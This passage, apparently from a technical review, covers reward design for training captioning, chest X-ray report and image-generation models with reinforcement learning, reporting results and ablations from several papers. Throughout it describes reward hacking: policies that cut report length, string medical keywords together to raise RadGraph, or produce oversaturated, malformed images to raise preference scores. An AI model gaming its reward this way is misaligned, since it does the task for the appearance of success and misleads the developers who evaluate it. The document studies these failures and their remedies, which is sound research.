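The image captions became much more complete but barely more accurate, and the video captions became less accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to true details missing from the reference captions. These omissions probably explain less of the drop on Dream-1K, where they used denser references and relaxed the matching for plausible details. A verifier that checks each claim against the image, as Perceval does, could address this problem but would require running another vision model.

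Longer captions also contain answers to more questions. In video training without a length reward, captions grew until more than 30% reached the maximum length. Yang and colleagues added a length reward that stays at 1 up to 2,048 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,072. This still allows captions of well over a thousand words.

The questions don't measure whether people enjoy reading a caption. A dull list of facts could earn as much reward as a well-written paragraph, so a developer who wants enjoyable captions still needs preference data.

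### Medical image reports

A chest X-ray report mainly states which of a fairly standard set of findings are present and where. The facts are more fixed than in a caption, and much of the difficulty in scoring a report is that the same findings can be worded in different ways. Researchers therefore compare the generated report with a radiologist's using several metrics that don't rely on exact wording.

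BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so related terms can match. The CheXbert model labels a report for 14 conditions, and SembScore measures how well the labels of two reports agree. RadGraph extracts clinical entities and the relations between them, such as an opacity and its location in the left lung. CheXprompt uses a language model as a judge to count clinical errors.

#### One composite reward, with its weights

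Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, combined all four to train UniRG-CXR, an 8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The first stage used

reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph

The weights come from RadCliQ, a composite metric that agrees with radiologists better than its individual parts do. The second stage kept these metrics and added the judge's error count:

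0.5 × 1 / (errors + 1)

A report with no errors gets the full 0.5, and one with a single error gets 0.25. Going from five errors to four adds only 0.017, so the formula rewards perfecting a good report far more than improving a bad one. Because the formula only counts errors, a minor error lowers the reward as much as a severe one would. The researchers left out the KL penalty in the first stage but restored it in the second to keep the policy from over-optimizing the judge.

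In the ablations, the combined reward gave the best RadCliQ score and more balanced gains than rewarding any single metric. Errors per report fell steadily when the reward included the error count, but fluctuated with no lasting improvement when it didn't. This fall is weak evidence by itself, because CheXprompt was used both to compute the reward and to measure the errors.

Ratings by four radiologists are more convincing. On a scale of 1 to 5, the radiologists gave UniRG-CXR 3.92 overall and GPT-5 3.77. The gap was wider for factual accuracy (4.32 against 3.77), but the total number of errors was nearly the same (2.49 and 2.58). These ratings compare finished models with different training data, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

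#### What single metrics do to a report

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. GLEU is a word-overlap score similar to BLEU. GREEN uses a language model to identify clinical errors and matching findings, and none of the runs used it as a reward.

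| Reward in training | CheXbert labels | RadGraph | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ (composite) | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadGraph | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph alone cut the reports to less than half their length and made them worse by nearly every other measure. The policy probably learned to leave out findings it predicted with low confidence. Even its final RadGraph score was lower than those of the other three runs, though the table reports a less strict version of the metric than the one used as the reward.

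*REVA-PO* (2026) describes another way to exploit RadGraph. The metric gives little weight to grammar, so a model can raise a report's score by stringing common medical keywords together. A policy trained with BLEU-4 as the reward did better on the other metrics than one trained with RadGraph.

Plain word overlap therefore works much better for X-ray reports than the caption example suggests. In Gundersen and colleagues' runs, GLEU came within about a point of the composite on clinical findings and beat it on GREEN. Radiologists use many standard phrases, which may explain why matching words often means matching facts. The researchers caution that GREEN can favor longer reports, and the GLEU reports were longer. Liu and colleagues found that their full reward clearly beat BLEU alone, but they measured this with RadCliQ, which they had designed the full reward to raise.

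Composite rewards have a clearer advantage for rare conditions. Any given rare disease appears in few X-rays, so a policy loses little on average by never mentioning it. In *EditGRPO* (2025), a reward made only of RadGraph and another entity-based metric lowered performance from 5.3% to 3.6% on a score that gives all 14 conditions equal weight. Adding the CheXbert labels to the reward remedied this. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) goes further by giving rare findings more weight in the reward.

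Each term added to a reward can also introduce a mistake. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang and colleagues give a capped bonus for each medical keyword in the report, whether or not the reference contains it, so a false diagnosis can earn the bonus. They also gradually shift weight from word and concept matching to a judge during training. On one dataset, adding the judge raised ROUGE-L from 0.258 to 0.271, but ROUGE-L is part of the reward, so the increase is weak evidence that the reports became more accurate.

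### Generated images

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. To train them with GRPO, developers add a little new randomness at each step, so the same prompt produces a group of different images. Each image serves as a response.

Suppose the prompt is "a red bus marked CENTRAL beside two bicycles". Developers can choose among several scorers.

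| Scorer | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and a program | A bus and two bicycles are present, in the right places | Distorted shapes, ugly colors |
| Text reader and a program | The letters spell CENTRAL | Everything except the letters |
| Preference model | People would like the image | Missing or miscounted objects |
| Vision-language judge | The image as a whole fits the prompt | Small structural faults |

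Detectors and text readers are neural networks, so only the final comparison is a rule. If a detector labels a half-melted bicycle as a bicycle, the program counts it. Researchers use "verifiable" loosely here. One example of a verifiable reward in Wu and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning in vision is a reward of 1 for any image whose similarity to the prompt, as computed by the neural network CLIP, passes a threshold.

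#### Each reward has its own failure

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with one reward at a time for about 3,000 steps. The rewards were HPS, a model of human preferences; the object detector Grounding DINO; and ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt.

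Each run mostly improved the kind of score it trained on. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that followed the prompt less well, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with the detector and ORM produced simple scenes built around the named objects, with lower scores for appearance. All the runs produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects.

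GPT-4o then graded images from the 7-billion-parameter version on a separate benchmark, WISE.

| Reward in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| The same, with ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

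HPS raised the aesthetic score and lowered the other two, as expected from reward hacking. Combining HPS with the detector scored better on all three measures than using either alone. The images still looked oversaturated and contained broken shapes, because neither reward penalizes broken shapes. Better benchmark results therefore don't rule out faults a person would notice. With the 1-billion-parameter version, every reward raised all three scores.

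To confirm this weakness, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible structural faults and the other didn't. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, about what guessing would give. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did in 149.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic faults. They used about 200 labeled images to search automatically for a better wording of the question, without retraining the model. With the new wording, the model picked the image without faults in 80% of pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised realism in every run. Aesthetic scores usually fell, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated color.

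ArtifactReward improved even T2I-R1, a method that already combines four rewards, raising the larger model's realism score from 0.59 to 0.64. The improvement came from adding a scorer for a fault that the existing rewards missed. Developers can also stop training before the images collapse, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping doesn't remove the cause.

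#### Comparing images in pairs

Preference models often give nearly identical scores to images from the same prompt, and GRPO's normalization turns those tiny gaps into full-size advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in image generation. Their method rewards each image with its win rate against the others in its group:

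win rate = comparisons won / (images in group − 1)

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with this reward and with three ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results on UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark of how well images follow prompts. CLIP measures how closely an image matches a text.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | Text in images | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
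|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 32.2 | 48.2 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 33.1 | 49.2 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 34.4 | 50.2 | 6.31 |
| Win rate in pairs | 69.5 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 6.52 |

Pairwise comparison did best throughout, but its lead was much smaller on T2I-CompBench, an outside test, than on the researchers' own benchmark, whose prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 again reduced the damage without eliminating it. The aesthetic score did not reliably indicate image quality, since it rose under every reward even though HPSv2 made the images oversaturated and UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

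The gain is better established than the explanation for it. Suppose a preference model scores four images 0.303, 0.302, 0.301 and 0.300. If pairwise comparisons produce the same order, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The win rates are much further apart than the scores, but GRPO converts both sets to the same advantages (+1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34), so spreading the scores out can't explain the gain. Win rates can help if they rank the images more accurately, and Wang and colleagues argue that choosing between two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one.

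Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because they also changed the scorer. The pairwise runs used UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning before choosing, while the ordinary run used plain UnifiedReward. Allowing ties, as in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, would address the noise more directly, because images that all tie get equal win rates and so produce no update.

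#### Questions about the image

Yang and colleagues later reversed their caption check to reward image generation. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about the prompt, such as what word appears on the bus. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B then answers them from the generated image alone, and its accuracy is the reward.

This raised FLUX.1-dev from 59.9 to 71.8 on UniGenBench and its score for text in images from 34.5 to 50.3. A newer generator, FLUX2 Klein 9B, improved only from 78.6 to 80.9. The training prompts were expanded versions of UniGenBench prompts, so these gains probably overstate the method's benefit, and the result isn't directly comparable with Pref-GRPO's.

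As with captions, the questions cover the contents of the prompt but not taste. An image can score full marks on them and still show a cyclist with three arms, so developers would also need a preference model and a check for structural faults.
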